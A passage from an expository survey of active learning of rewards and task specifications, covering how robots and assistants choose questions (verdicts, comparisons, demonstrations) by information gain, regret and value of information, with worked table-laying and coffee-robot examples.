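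Shah and colleagues tested the criteria on a robot arm that set out eight objects, three of which had to be placed in a fixed order. The belief they used, learned from 30 demonstrations, contained 25 formulas, and the true one was the fourth most likely. The most likely formula lacked one of the required orders, so the robot made mistakes in 8 of 20 executions when it followed that formula. It made none when it used the minimum regret criterion. In 20,000 simulated executions with the minimum regret criterion, the robot broke the rules 3 times.

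This safety makes the robot less flexible. In simulation, the minimum regret robot used 1,962 of the 6,720 correct orders for the eight objects, while the robot that accepted a 30% risk of dropping the true formula used 4,882. A robot that follows every rule that might apply will follow some that aren't part of the task. In the small example, it requires a plate that the household may not want, and it can't finish the task if all the plates are in the dishwasher.

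### One bowl, one verdict

To find out whether the plate matters, the robot has to perform an execution on which the two formulas disagree. It can already find one from the reward machine, because each final state has a reward R, and the chance of acceptance there is (1 + R)/2. Shah and colleagues choose the final state with the reward nearest to zero, where the chance of acceptance is nearest to 50%.

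They then reuse the machine with different rewards: 1 for the chosen final state, 0 for the states on the way to it and −1 for all others. Reinforcement learning on these rewards produces a policy that steers the robot to the doubtful final state.

| End of the execution | Plate-first (0.3) | Plate-optional (0.7) | Chance of acceptance | Reward for doing the task | Reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
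| Plate, then bowl, no fork | acceptable | acceptable | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1 |
| Bowl with no plate before it, no fork | unacceptable | acceptable | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Fork on the table | unacceptable | unacceptable | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1 |

So the robot puts down the bowl and stops. It would now lose a point for placing the plate first, because after that no execution can distinguish the formulas. If the expert accepts the bowl without a plate, the plate-optional formula has probability 1, and if the expert rejects it, the plate-first formula does. Either verdict reduces the entropy of the robot's belief from 0.88 bits to zero.

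Choosing the ending with predicted acceptance nearest to 50% is uncertainty sampling, the score that could rank a useless question about an apple above every other. It is safe here if the expert never errs. An execution either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so the verdict is certain once the formula is known. Information gain then has no uncertainty to subtract, and both scores choose the same execution. An execution that every candidate formula judges alike has a predicted acceptance of 0 or 1 and scores zero on both. If the expert makes mistakes, uncertainty sampling can again rank a useless question highest.

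The method learns from verdicts in a flawed way, because the counting argument assumes that somebody picked the execution from among the acceptable ones. That is true of a demonstration but not of an execution that the robot picked. Suppose the robot places the plate and then the bowl, and the expert accepts. The expert would certainly accept this execution under either formula, so the belief should stay at 0.3 and 0.7. But the likelihood that Shah and colleagues use for both demonstrations and verdicts would raise plate-first to 0.46. The active learner mostly avoids such uninformative executions, but it still gives formulas that agree with a verdict unequal credit, depending on how many clauses they have.

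### Confident and wrong

Shah and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, with up to five places to visit, often in a required order, and up to five threats to avoid. In each run they drew a true formula at random and gave the learner two demonstrations that satisfied it. The learner then received between one and six further executions. The active learner chose its own queries, a second learner performed random actions and asked for verdicts on the results, and a third got more demonstrations. They did 200 runs for each number of queries. They measured success by the overlap between the learned and true formulas (the number of clauses in both divided by the number in either), averaged over the learner's belief.

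The active learner's belief matched the true formula best, and its lead grew with the number of executions. Random queries reduced the entropy of the belief most slowly. The learner given only demonstrations ended up about as certain as the active learner, but less accurate.

The likelihood explains how this can happen. Suppose an expert doesn't care whether the plate goes first but always puts it down first out of habit. Each demonstration doubles the odds that "plate first" is a rule, so its probability rises from 0.30 to 0.46, 0.63, 0.77, 0.87 and, after five demonstrations, 0.93. After eight it is 0.99. A single acceptable execution that didn't start with the plate, such as one that started with the bowl, would show that the rule is wrong, but this expert never gives one. The authors also suggest that repeated identical demonstrations make the learner overconfident in a rule that is too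 strict.

The same thing happened with real people in the 2021 work on learning from demonstrations, in which six participants laid a table a total of 71 times. With one of the starting beliefs the researchers tried, the most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon, a rule nobody had set. Only four of the 71 demonstrations had broken it.

A more careful expert would vary the demonstrations to show what is optional. Shah (2021), in *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, studied how much learning depends on this care. When the robot could choose whether to request a demonstration or a verdict, it converged on the true specification even when the expert made no effort to pick instructive examples.

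Considering the whole belief when choosing a query also helps. In Shah and Shah's preliminary experiments, a learner that built each query by modifying only the most likely formula remained less certain than one that looked for the most doubtful ending across all the formulas.

The simulated experts never made mistakes, and their formulas came from the same distribution that the learner started with. A real household could have a rule that the template can't express, and the learner would not find that rule however many verdicts it received.

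### Teaching a robot to lay a table

The user study began in the laboratory and moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. Eighteen people took part in person and twelve operated the robot remotely. Hardware failures kept three of the in-person participants from finishing, which left 27. Each gave two demonstrations and judged three executions that the robot chose. The robot then laid the table three more times as a test.

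Twenty-one participants taught a task in which all five objects had to be on the table, with the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. The other six taught a less restrictive task, in which the dinner plate and then the bowl were required, the knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

The robot laid the table correctly in every test. The median similarity between its belief and the true formula was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94). The true formula was the most likely one for 14 of the 21 people who taught the first task and 2 of the 6 who taught the second. The most likely formula was wrong by one clause for another four people on the first task and two on the second.

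The minimum regret criterion should produce perfect tables even from imperfect formulas. The robot tries to satisfy every plausible formula at once, so an extra rule makes it stricter without making the table wrong. For the same reason, the tests are weak evidence of whether it learned what was optional. To learn that the fork is optional, it has to find out that the expert accepts tables both with and without one, and five executions are few for learning that along with everything else. The lower score on the second task fits this explanation, though six people are too few to be sure. The study also had no group whose robot asked random questions or none, so the evidence that the choice of query matters comes from the simulation.

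### Keeping every formula that fits

An older method from computer science learns rules by asking questions, without using probabilities. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed how to learn an automaton, a simple machine that accepts some sequences of events and rejects others, from two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether one sequence is acceptable, which amounts to asking for a verdict. In an equivalence query, the learner asks whether its whole hypothesis is exactly right. If it isn't, the expert must supply a sequence on which it fails.

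*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes two earlier learners for temporal logic that rely on equivalence queries (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019; Linard and Tůmová, 2020). In an equivalence query, the expert checks a proposed formula and constructs a counterexample if it is wrong. There is little point in asking a householder to do this, because someone who can do it could probably have written the formula in the first place.

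Roy and Huang's own learner needs only verdicts. It builds a version space, the set of all formulas up to a certain size that agree with every verdict so far, and searches it as follows:

1. Get verdicts on a few initial executions, and take the smallest formula that fits them all as the hypothesis.
2. Pick a rival from the version space.
3. Look for an execution on which the hypothesis and the rival disagree. If none exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, so drop the rival without bothering the expert.
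4. Otherwise ask the expert about that execution. Remove every formula that disagrees with the verdict, and if the hypothesis is among them, put the rival in its place.
5. Stop when every remaining formula means the same as the hypothesis.

Step 3 uses the same technique as the reward machine. The software tracks what remains of both formulas after each possible event, trying short sequences before long ones, and stops at the first sequence that satisfies one formula and violates the other. For plate-first and plate-optional, the shortest such sequence is the single step of putting down the bowl, so this method produces the same question as Shah and colleagues.

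Roy and Huang illustrate the search with a robot that collects and delivers objects. After each pickup, the robot must make a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner's hypothesis requires only that a delivery come sometime later than each pickup, and the rival formula is the true one. The learner asks the expert about an execution with two pickups in a row and then a delivery. The hypothesis allows this execution, but the expert rejects it, which refutes the hypothesis.

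Program synthesis uses a similar idea. Software writes a program from a few examples of inputs and outputs, and usually many programs fit. A program that fits the example "Jane Smith" → "Smith" might return the last word or the second word. The input "Mary Ann Jones" distinguishes the two, since one program returns "Jones" and the other "Ann", and the user only has to say which is right. Le, Raza and Perelman (2017), in *Interactive Program Synthesis*, treat this kind of feedback as one of three ways to make synthesis interactive, and note that users of program synthesis are typically not programmers. A user who can type the correct output gives more information than a yes or no, but a robot's expert would have to demonstrate the task to give as much.

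### What the guarantee covers

Because step 5 is exhaustive, Roy and Huang can prove that the learner finds a specification equivalent to the true formula. The expert's verdicts always agree with the true formula, so they never remove it from the version space. Each query separates two formulas that differ in meaning, so each verdict removes at least one meaning. If the formulas in the search have M different meanings, the learner needs at most M − 1 queries after the initial sample.

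The proof assumes that the version space initially contains the true formula and that the search in step 3 finds a distinguishing execution whenever one exists. The bound is useless as a forecast because M can be enormous, but it shows that the search can't stop at a wrong formula. The proof also assumes that every verdict is correct. A single mistaken verdict permanently removes the true formula, just as it would remove the true weights in Shi and Knox's method, whereas the belief in Shah and colleagues' method can recover from a mistake.

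If the robot works in a known environment, the learner asks only about executions that can happen there. Formulas that differ only on impossible executions then count as equivalent. For a simulated taxi, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver" are the same specification, because the taxi can't deliver anyone it hasn't picked up. Shah and colleagues, by comparison, first choose the doubtful ending from the reward machine, then look for actions that lead to it.

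### Thirty-six specifications

Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas with a simulated expert. For 20 of them, any sequence of events was possible. The other 16 were set in four small environments: an office, the taxi and two layouts in which an agent needs a key to open a door. They ran the learner five times on each target.

The exhaustive learner found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 verdicts for unrestricted sequences, including ten on random executions at the start, and 12.5 in the environments. The largest targets took 20.9 verdicts on average, and the learner generated 3.9 million formulas per run for them. Halving 3.9 million candidates until one is left would take 22 questions, so the learner did about as well as perfect halving. It can need fewer questions than halving because many of the formulas are equivalent.

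The choice of rival mattered surprisingly little, given how much effort goes into acquisition functions. One version of the learner favoured rivals whose distinguishing execution would split the version space most evenly, which is the closest equivalent to asking where either verdict is equally likely. It needed 15.7 verdicts, against 16.2 for a version that took rivals in order of size. Without the ten initial executions, the figures are 5.7 and 6.2, a reduction of 8%. When verdicts are error-free, any execution that separates two remaining candidates is a reasonably good query, and a verdict usually rules out many more formulas than the one it was meant to test.

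Stopping early did much more harm. A version that stopped when the three highest-ranked rivals produced no question succeeded in 64 to 100 of 100 unrestricted runs, depending on how it ranked the rivals, and in only 40 to 64 of the 80 runs in environments. The worst ranking for unrestricted sequences put the rivals most similar to the hypothesis first. These are often paraphrases of it, which yield no question.

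Testing on random executions afterwards caught such failures reliably only for unrestricted sequences, where 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong formulas. In the environments, 60 tests exposed 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 tests exposed 21. An agent that moves at random seldom gets far enough, for instance through the locked door, to reach a situation where the wrong formula and the right one disagree, so a wrong formula can look almost perfect under random testing. Software that can't make equivalence queries often approximates them with this kind of sampling.

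The method's main practical limit is the size of the version space. For the largest targets, a run took about 8 seconds. When Roy and Huang allowed the search to include formulas one size larger, one run generated 31.4 million formulas, took 70 seconds and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. The learner was also given a maximum formula size only one above the target's true size, which nobody would know in practice, and no human has used the method yet.

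### Hints in plain language

An expert who rejects an execution often knows why it is wrong, but the verdict doesn't include the reason. Roy and Huang's learner can therefore ask what kind of problem there is: something happened that shouldn't, something is missing, the order is wrong, a task is unfinished, or an event happens too often or too rarely. If the expert says that something is missing, the learner asks what it is and when it should happen. The answer "every pickup needs a delivery" becomes a formula that the target must imply. In their experiments, Roy and Huang assumed that answers were translated into formulas correctly and did not test this.

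The learner can use a hint about the kind of problem in two ways. It can rank the formulas, comparing those that fit the hint first, or prune them, searching only those that fit and widening the search if none agrees with the verdicts. Pruning with correct hints reduced the number of verdicts by 10% for unrestricted sequences and by 16% in the environments, while ranking hardly changed it.

With incorrect hints, the exhaustive learner still succeeded every time under ranking, but pruning caused failures. When the expert named the wrong kind of problem, pruning succeeded in 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs in environments. When the stated requirement was wrong, it succeeded in 58 of 100. A wrong hint can confine the search to a set that lacks the true formula but contains another that fits all the verdicts, and the learner then does not search further. Some of these failures are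 technicalities, such as a formula that differs from the target only when nothing happens. Even so, saving two verdicts out of sixteen does not seem worth the risk of losing the guarantee.

Other systems use language from the start. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, generate candidate formulas from one example and a sentence describing the task, then ask the user about behaviours that distinguish them. This takes only a few questions, but Roy and Huang note that the small set of candidates may not include what the user meant. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses a logic that many robotics researchers apply to continuous measurements such as speed and distance. This suits tasks where "near the stove" must be defined as a distance in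 centimetres.

### Comparisons as a substitute for verdicts

All these methods assume that people can say whether an execution is acceptable. A separate group, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023), doubts this in *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, citing evidence that people are relatively bad at such verdicts and find it easier to say which of two executions they prefer. Their learner asks both kinds of question, with a penalty for each that the designer can set, and it can avoid a substantial number of verdicts by asking for more comparisons.

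A comparison does not directly show which executions are acceptable, so learning the rules from comparisons requires the assumption that nobody prefers an unacceptable execution to an acceptable one. Suppose one candidate formula allows only the first of two executions and another allows only the second. A preference for either execution then refutes the formula that allows only the other, without a verdict on either.

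This fails in the dinner table example because plate-optional allows every execution that plate-first allows, so no such pair exists. The robot can still ask the expert to compare the bare bowl with the plate followed by the bowl. If the expert prefers the bare bowl, or likes both equally, plate-first is wrong. But an expert who prefers the execution with the plate may require the plate or merely like it, and the robot can find out which only by asking for a verdict on the bare bowl.

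## Should a question improve the reward estimate or the behaviour?

Information gain, as used so far for rewards, counts any reduction in uncertainty about the objective. But the robot only has to choose an execution, and quite different reward functions may lead it to choose the same one. A question can therefore make the reward estimate more accurate without changing what the robot does.

### Four foods, two questions

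*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can make four moves through a small grid that contains walls, a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better. The robot doesn't know how much the person likes each kind, but it can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry but not the pear, and one also collects the apple while the other collects the corn.

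A system has to ask about all four foods to estimate the reward function accurately, but only about the apple and the corn to choose between the routes. The cherry adds the same amount to both routes, and the pear adds nothing to either. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which studies agents that pay to observe rewards, similarly argues that it isn't worth paying to observe the rewards of states that every policy must pass through, because they can't affect the choice of policy.

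### Information-directed reward learning

In larger problems nobody can list the plausible routes by hand. The method that Lindner and colleagues propose finds them from the belief:

1. Draw several reward functions at random from the belief. This is called Thompson sampling.
2. Use reinforcement learning to compute a good policy for each. These are the candidate policies.
3. For every pair of candidates, work out how uncertain the difference between their returns is. (The return is the total reward a policy can expect to collect.) Keep the pair whose difference has the highest entropy.
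4. Among the available queries, ask the one with the highest information gain about that difference.
5. Update the belief and repeat. At the end, train a policy on the average reward under the belief.

In the food example, the difference between the two returns is the apple's rating minus the corn's. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the four ratings are independent bell curves, each with a variance of 1. The difference then has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple would reduce this to 1, a gain of half a bit, while a rating of the cherry would leave it at 2. All four foods would score equally on information gain about the reward.

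These calculations are exact when the belief is a Gaussian process. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, so the difference between two returns is also Gaussian. The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so step 3 finds the largest variance and step 4 finds the query that will leave the smallest variance.

Lindner and colleagues give two reasons against choosing questions to maximise information about which policy is best. The system would have to track a probability for every possible policy, and it would use questions to distinguish policies with almost the same return.

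### Twenty ratings in a corridor

The experiments tested the method with simulated experts. In two of the tasks, a simulated robot (a jointed swimmer in one, a four-legged "ant" in the other) had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the expert rated short clips of its movement. The table gives the regret after 20 ratings, which is how far the learned policy's return fell short of that of a policy trained on the true reward.

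| How the system chose its queries | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain on the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information-directed, with 20 updates of the candidate policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Information-directed, with one update at the start | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by information gain on the reward did no better here than choosing them at random. Both methods spread their questions over the whole corridor, including parts that did not affect the current decision. The information-directed learner first asked about clips near the starting position and moved on to others as its policy improved. Its policies were much better, though its reward estimate was not necessarily more accurate overall.

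The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In a driving task like Sadigh's, the method beat information gain on the reward only slightly. Lindner and colleagues also tested a version with a neural reward model on eight standard control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with 1,400 comparisons per task. On average it learned faster than the alternatives. It was clearly better at making a one-legged robot hop, about equal on a two-legged walker, and worse than random queries on the "half-cheetah", a two-legged runner.

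Some of this variation may be due mainly to which executions each method could ask about, rather than to its acquisition function. The information-directed learner could also ask about executions of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. This extra supply of queries usually helped, but the learner did better without it on the standard swimmer task.

Training all those candidate policies makes the method slow. A run in the corridors took about 40 hours, against two or three for the simpler methods. Updating the candidates only once cut the time to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but regret was much higher. The neural version took about 80 hours on one graphics processor, against 20. Forty hours is a long time to choose which 20 ratings of short clips to request, so the method makes most sense when each answer needs a scarce specialist or an expensive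 test.

### Showing the two paths it would be worst to confuse

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, look for the worst mistake the robot could still make. Their system samples possible weightings and computes the best path for each. For each pair of weightings, it calculates how bad each one's best path would be if the other were true. It adds these two regrets, multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both weightings, and shows the expert the pair of paths with the highest result.

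For the coffee robot's paths A and B, wrongly assuming that the owner cares about the laptop would give a regret of 2, and wrongly assuming that the owner cares about the person would give a regret of 1. The score is ½ × ½ × (2 + 1) = 0.75. Regret here is a difference, whereas Wilde and colleagues use ratios, but the idea is the same. The apple question would score zero, because choosing the wrong path gives no regret under either hypothesis.

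They compared this with the information-gain method of Bıyık and colleagues, using simulated users who answered ten questions per run. In the most telling test, a mobile robot had to cross a space with 18 areas where a user might want or not want traffic. With travel time, this gave 19 unknown weights. Both methods learned the weights equally badly. But with maximum-regret questions, nearly every run had found the user's best path after five questions, while with information gain the average path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight.

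This task suits maximum regret unusually well. The planner had only 5 to 32 paths to choose from, depending on the start and goal, so five questions that each halved the options would be enough to identify the right one. That is far easier than estimating 19 weights. In the driving task, with four features, the two methods found equally good paths by the end, although information gain estimated the weights more accurately. With more features, information gain stopped improving after six questions, while maximum regret kept improving.

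Maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer, although they aren't chosen for this. Simulated drivers chose the path that was truly better for them 94% of the time, compared with 84% for information-gain questions. If mistaking one path for another would cause high regret, the two usually differ a lot in reward, and the answer model predicts few mistakes on such pairs.

The method is less general than Lindner and colleagues' method. It can only compare complete executions that are optimal under some weighting, so it can't use ratings or short clips. It also needs a planner that can find the best path for any weights.

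### Regret without probabilities

All these scores need a belief, so somebody has to choose a starting one. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, avoid this by keeping only a lower and an upper limit on the reward of each action in each state. A policy's maximum regret is the most it could lose, compared with the best policy, under any reward function within those limits. Under the minimax regret criterion, the system picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret. In the kitchen, if the maximum regret is 1 for path A and 2 for path B, a robot choosing between them would take A without assigning any probabilities.

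Each question asks whether one reward is at least the midpoint between its current lower and upper bounds, so either answer halves the gap between them. The system chooses which reward to ask about using two policies: its current policy and the policy that would beat it by the most in the worst case. It multiplies each reward's gap by how often either policy would collect that reward, and asks about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects scores zero however uncertain it is, so the system does not ask about it.

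In 20 small random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the system needed fewer than 100 questions on average to reduce its maximum regret to zero. At that point its policy was provably optimal, although 67.8% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained. A simpler rule that always halved the widest gap left only 15.6% of the uncertainty, but its regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem, allocating computing resources between two servers, the system asked about only 12% of the 900 rewards before regret was almost zero.

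As in Shi and Knox's method, one wrong answer can permanently rule out the true reward. Exact minimax regret is also slow to compute and was feasible only for small problems, though a faster approximation came close. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) extends the worst-case approach to other kinds of feedback. It scores feedback by how much the feedback is guaranteed to help with the reward's intended use.

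### What an answer is worth

The expected value of information measures a question in units of reward:

value = average over answers of (best expected return after the answer) − best expected return now.

Before the coffee question, the robot's best choice is path A, worth 1.0. The answer "A" has probability 0.57 and raises the value of path A to 1.53. The answer "B" has probability 0.43 and makes path B the better choice, worth 0.86. The probability-weighted average is 1.25, so asking the question gains 0.25. If the owner's time and annoyance outweigh that gain, the robot should carry the coffee without asking.

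Now suppose the robot is 95% sure that the owner cares about the person. The same question would still provide 0.07 bits of information, but its value is zero because the robot would take path A after either answer. Several "B" answers in a row could change the robot's choice, but a score based only on the next question doesn't include that possibility.

The prenatal testing system of Chajewska and colleagues chose its questions this way in 2000. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies the idea to a robot that is already at work. Its simulated car can ask the user to compare two immediate actions, such as slowing down and changing lane, but only when the best available question is worth more than a set threshold. The car scored higher, with fewer questions, than one alternative that asked at random moments and another that asked when it was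 unsure how good its best action was. People in an online study also preferred its questions and its driving. Neither alternative used information gain, so the paper doesn't show which of the two ways of scoring questions is better.

(The formula they print takes the best action separately for each possible reward function and then averages. This would make every question worth exactly zero, because it assumes that the robot already knows the true reward when it acts. The text describes the correct order, which is to average first and then choose one action.)

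*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two aims for language-model assistants that receive ambiguous requests. Its assistant keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user means, simulates the answers to possible questions, and asks a question only if the expected improvement in its response exceeds the penalty for asking. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a version that instead chose questions by information gain gave answers of similar or slightly better quality. But the versions designed to reduce uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version when all ran on GPT-5.4-mini.

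The same assistant planned household tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59% of them, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, and it did so with about a fifth as many questions. Language models played the users in both tests. The assistant also has to estimate how good each response would be, and if that estimate is poor, its estimate of a question's value will be poor too.

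### When the two targets coincide

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) compared the two targets using the same learner in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The system chooses a state, and the expert demonstrates what to do there. One acquisition function measures information about the reward, while the other measures information about the current policy's mistakes, meaning whether each alternative action would be better than the chosen one, and if so whether by a little or a lot. The second function gives more weight to states that the policy visits often.

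On a 10-by-10 grid with random rewards and only two possible starting squares, choosing queries by the policy-focused score brought regret to zero within 50 queries, while the reward-focused score lagged behind. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two scores did about equally well at improving both the reward estimate and the behaviour. A good policy from two starting squares crosses only a small part of the grid, so the exact rewards elsewhere matter little to the agent's behaviour. When the agent can start anywhere, almost every square affects some decision.

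On the larger grid, the policy-focused score did better than the reward-focused one only when it weighted each decision by how often that decision would come up.

Bajgar and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries that the unweighted policy-focused score needs before the policy is probably close to optimal. The limit matters in principle because some earlier scores can keep selecting the same uninformative state forever. However, it is too high to help predict how many queries a task will need. For 100 squares, four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and the accuracy they used in the experiment, the limit is more than a trillion queries.

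Choosing questions by either kind of score can work far better than choosing at random. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated lunar lander learned much faster with either information gain on the reward or a score based on the risk of high regret. *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025) uses no reward model and chooses which rewards to have labelled by how much the labels should improve the policy.

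### Deciding which rewards count as the same

A designer may want something between the exact weights and one best policy, such as a reward function that ranks all executions correctly. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer supply a similarity function f, which says how alike two reward functions are in the respects that matter. The system then asks the question after which two reward functions drawn at random from the belief should be most alike:

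score = sum over answers of [average of P(answer | R) × P(answer | R′) × f(R, R′)] / P(answer).

R and R′ are independent draws from the current belief, so the system doesn't have to compute a new belief for every possible answer.

For the coffee robot, let f be 1 if two reward functions lead to the same choice of path and 0 otherwise. Two reward functions drawn from the robot's belief agree half the time before the question and 69% of the time, on average, after it. If the robot also had two versions of the "person" hypothesis, both leading to path A, f would be 1 for that pair and the robot would gain nothing by telling them apart. Information gain is the special case in which f gives credit for identifying the exact parameters.

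This generality can reduce computation. Calculating maximum regret requires the best execution for every candidate reward, which may mean solving a hard planning problem each time. Ellis and colleagues use versions of f that can be calculated from a fixed set of executions, for example by checking whether two reward functions would rank them alike. The designer still has to decide which differences are harmless, and the system will not generate questions about differences that do not affect f.

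### One environment or many

The food robot saved two questions by never learning what the pear is worth. If someone moves a wall and brings the pear within reach, the robot will need that value and not have it. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which is designed to find a good policy in one environment, may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises. They suggest aiming for good policies over a range of environments instead.

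Wilde and colleagues found evidence that seems to point the other way. They generated 8,000 estimates of simulated drivers' weights and measured the quality of the path each produced in one traffic scene and in five others, where the second car started from a different place. Path quality in the first scene had a correlation of 0.92 with quality in the others, compared with 0.28 for the accuracy of the weights. But these scenes were very similar, and the same few features mattered in all of them. For the mobile robot, neither measure predicted path quality once the start and goal changed, because each weight applied to one area and a new route crossed different areas. The driving estimates were also random, whereas a learner that skips questions irrelevant to the current scene may have errors concentrated in the weights that matter in a new one.

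Ellis and colleagues address this by calculating f on executions from the environment where the robot will work, even if the expert only sees executions from another. In one simulation, they learned where a patient wants a spoon by asking about one make of robot arm, then tested the result on another make. They also learned a score for writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and tested it on a philosophy forum. In both cases, the rewards learned with their method transferred better than those learned with information gain. However, the answers came from simulated people. The method also requires the designer to have examples from the new environment in advance.

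In some settings, the system can choose the environment in which the expert acts. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) does this with demonstrations. Each available environment has its own dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state), and the expert's behaviour there reveals some combinations of reward weights but not others. For each combination, the system computes the ratio of what a demonstration in that environment would reveal to what it already knows. The environment's score is the largest of these ratios, and the system asks for the next demonstration in the environment with the highest score.

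After 100 demonstrations in small random problems, the learned rewards were tested on 1,000 new environments. The numbers are the worst loss in return, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| Where the expert gave demonstrations | Ten environments that all differ about equally | Ten environments that differ unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| In one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| In all ten, taking turns | 3.2 | 19.6 |
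| In the environment with the highest score | 2.9 | 12.6 |

When the environments all differed about equally, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one, and cycling through them worked almost as well as choosing among them. Choosing helped much more when some environments were near-duplicates and others were unusual. In a separate test with 100 mazes, the system did as well with 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose as with 100 when it cycled through the mazes. It often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. An expert who wanders aimlessly in such a maze shows that no reachable square is better than any other.

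Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other comes from combinations of weights that none of the available environments reveals, so more demonstrations in those environments can't reduce it. If the pear is out of reach in all of them, the expert's routes will never show what it is worth, though the person who set up the grid could have asked for a rating instead.

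## Is it enough to choose one question at a time, and when should the asking stop?

Almost every method so far scores the next question as if it were the last. This approach, called greedy selection, can miss a question that reveals little by itself but makes later questions far more useful.

### Planning ahead

A robot that adapts its questions to the expert's answers would have to plan a tree of questions, with one first question, a second question for each possible answer to the first, and so on. If the robot asks ten questions with two possible answers each, the tree has 1,023 positions to fill. With 100 candidate questions for each position, there are 100^1,023 possible trees.

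Clever search can skip most of the possible plans, but finding the best one is still hard. In *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) cite a proof that finding the plan that identifies one of n hypotheses with the fewest questions is NP-hard, even if the expert never makes a mistake. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Guaranteeing a plan close to the shortest is also NP-hard if the allowed ratio between their numbers of questions grows more slowly than log n.

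### Diminishing returns

The usual defence of greedy selection relies on submodularity, the mathematical form of diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the information that the answers to a set of questions S are expected to provide. Then f is submodular if adding a question q to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

f(S with q) − f(S) ≥ f(T with q) − f(T), whenever T contains S.

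Information gain has this property if each answer depends only on the question and the expert's objective. The coffee question provides 0.30 bits when the two hypotheses are equally likely. A second pair of paths with the same rewards adds only 0.19 bits on average, because its answer partly repeats the first.

Suppose the greedy learner has so far gained less information than the best set of k questions would provide.

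1. Adding all k of those questions would close the gap.
2. By diminishing returns, at least one of them would close 1/k of the gap by itself.
3. The greedy learner picks the best single question, so it closes at least that much.
4. After m questions, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^m of the original, which is less than e^(−m/k).

Greedy selection gets at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the information in the best set of the same number of questions. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues state the result in a different form. If the robot asks ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence contains, its greedy questions are at least 1 − ε times as informative as that sequence. To guarantee 90% of the information, the robot needs 2.3 times as many questions.

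However, this argument compares only sets of questions chosen before the expert answers any of them. It doesn't cover a competing method that picks its second question based on the first answer. Bıyık later acknowledged in his thesis that the guarantee no longer holds when questions depend on earlier answers, and *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point.

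### When an answer makes the next question more valuable

A performance guarantee relative to adaptive plans needs a stronger property, adaptive submodularity. This means that the expected gain from a question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. *Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) notes that a function can be submodular for fixed sets without having this property.

Information gain lacks this property, even in the kitchen example. If the robot is 95% sure that the owner cares about the person, the coffee question provides 0.07 bits. If the robot then gets the unexpected answer "B", its confidence drops to 76%, and another question with the same rewards would provide 0.24 bits. Averaged over both possible first answers, the second question provides only 0.05 bits, so diminishing returns hold on average but not after every answer.

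Volume removal has the adaptive property, according to Myers, Bıyık and their co-authors. But its guarantee covers only the volume removed, and a question about two identical paths also maximises that volume.

Greedy information gain has a better guarantee when experts never make mistakes. It then amounts to asking the question expected to eliminate the most probability, and its expected number of questions is within a factor proportional to log n of the minimum.

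### Cutting edges

Golovin, Krause and Ray looked for a greedy score that keeps a guarantee when the aim is to make the right decision, such as choosing the best path, instead of identifying the exact objective. They group the hypotheses into classes, with one class for each decision, and proceed as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that belong to different classes. Its weight is the product of their probabilities.
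2. When an answer rules out a hypothesis, cut all of its edges.
3. Ask the question with the highest expected weight of cut edges per unit of cost.
4. Stop when no edges remain, since every surviving hypothesis then leads to the same decision.

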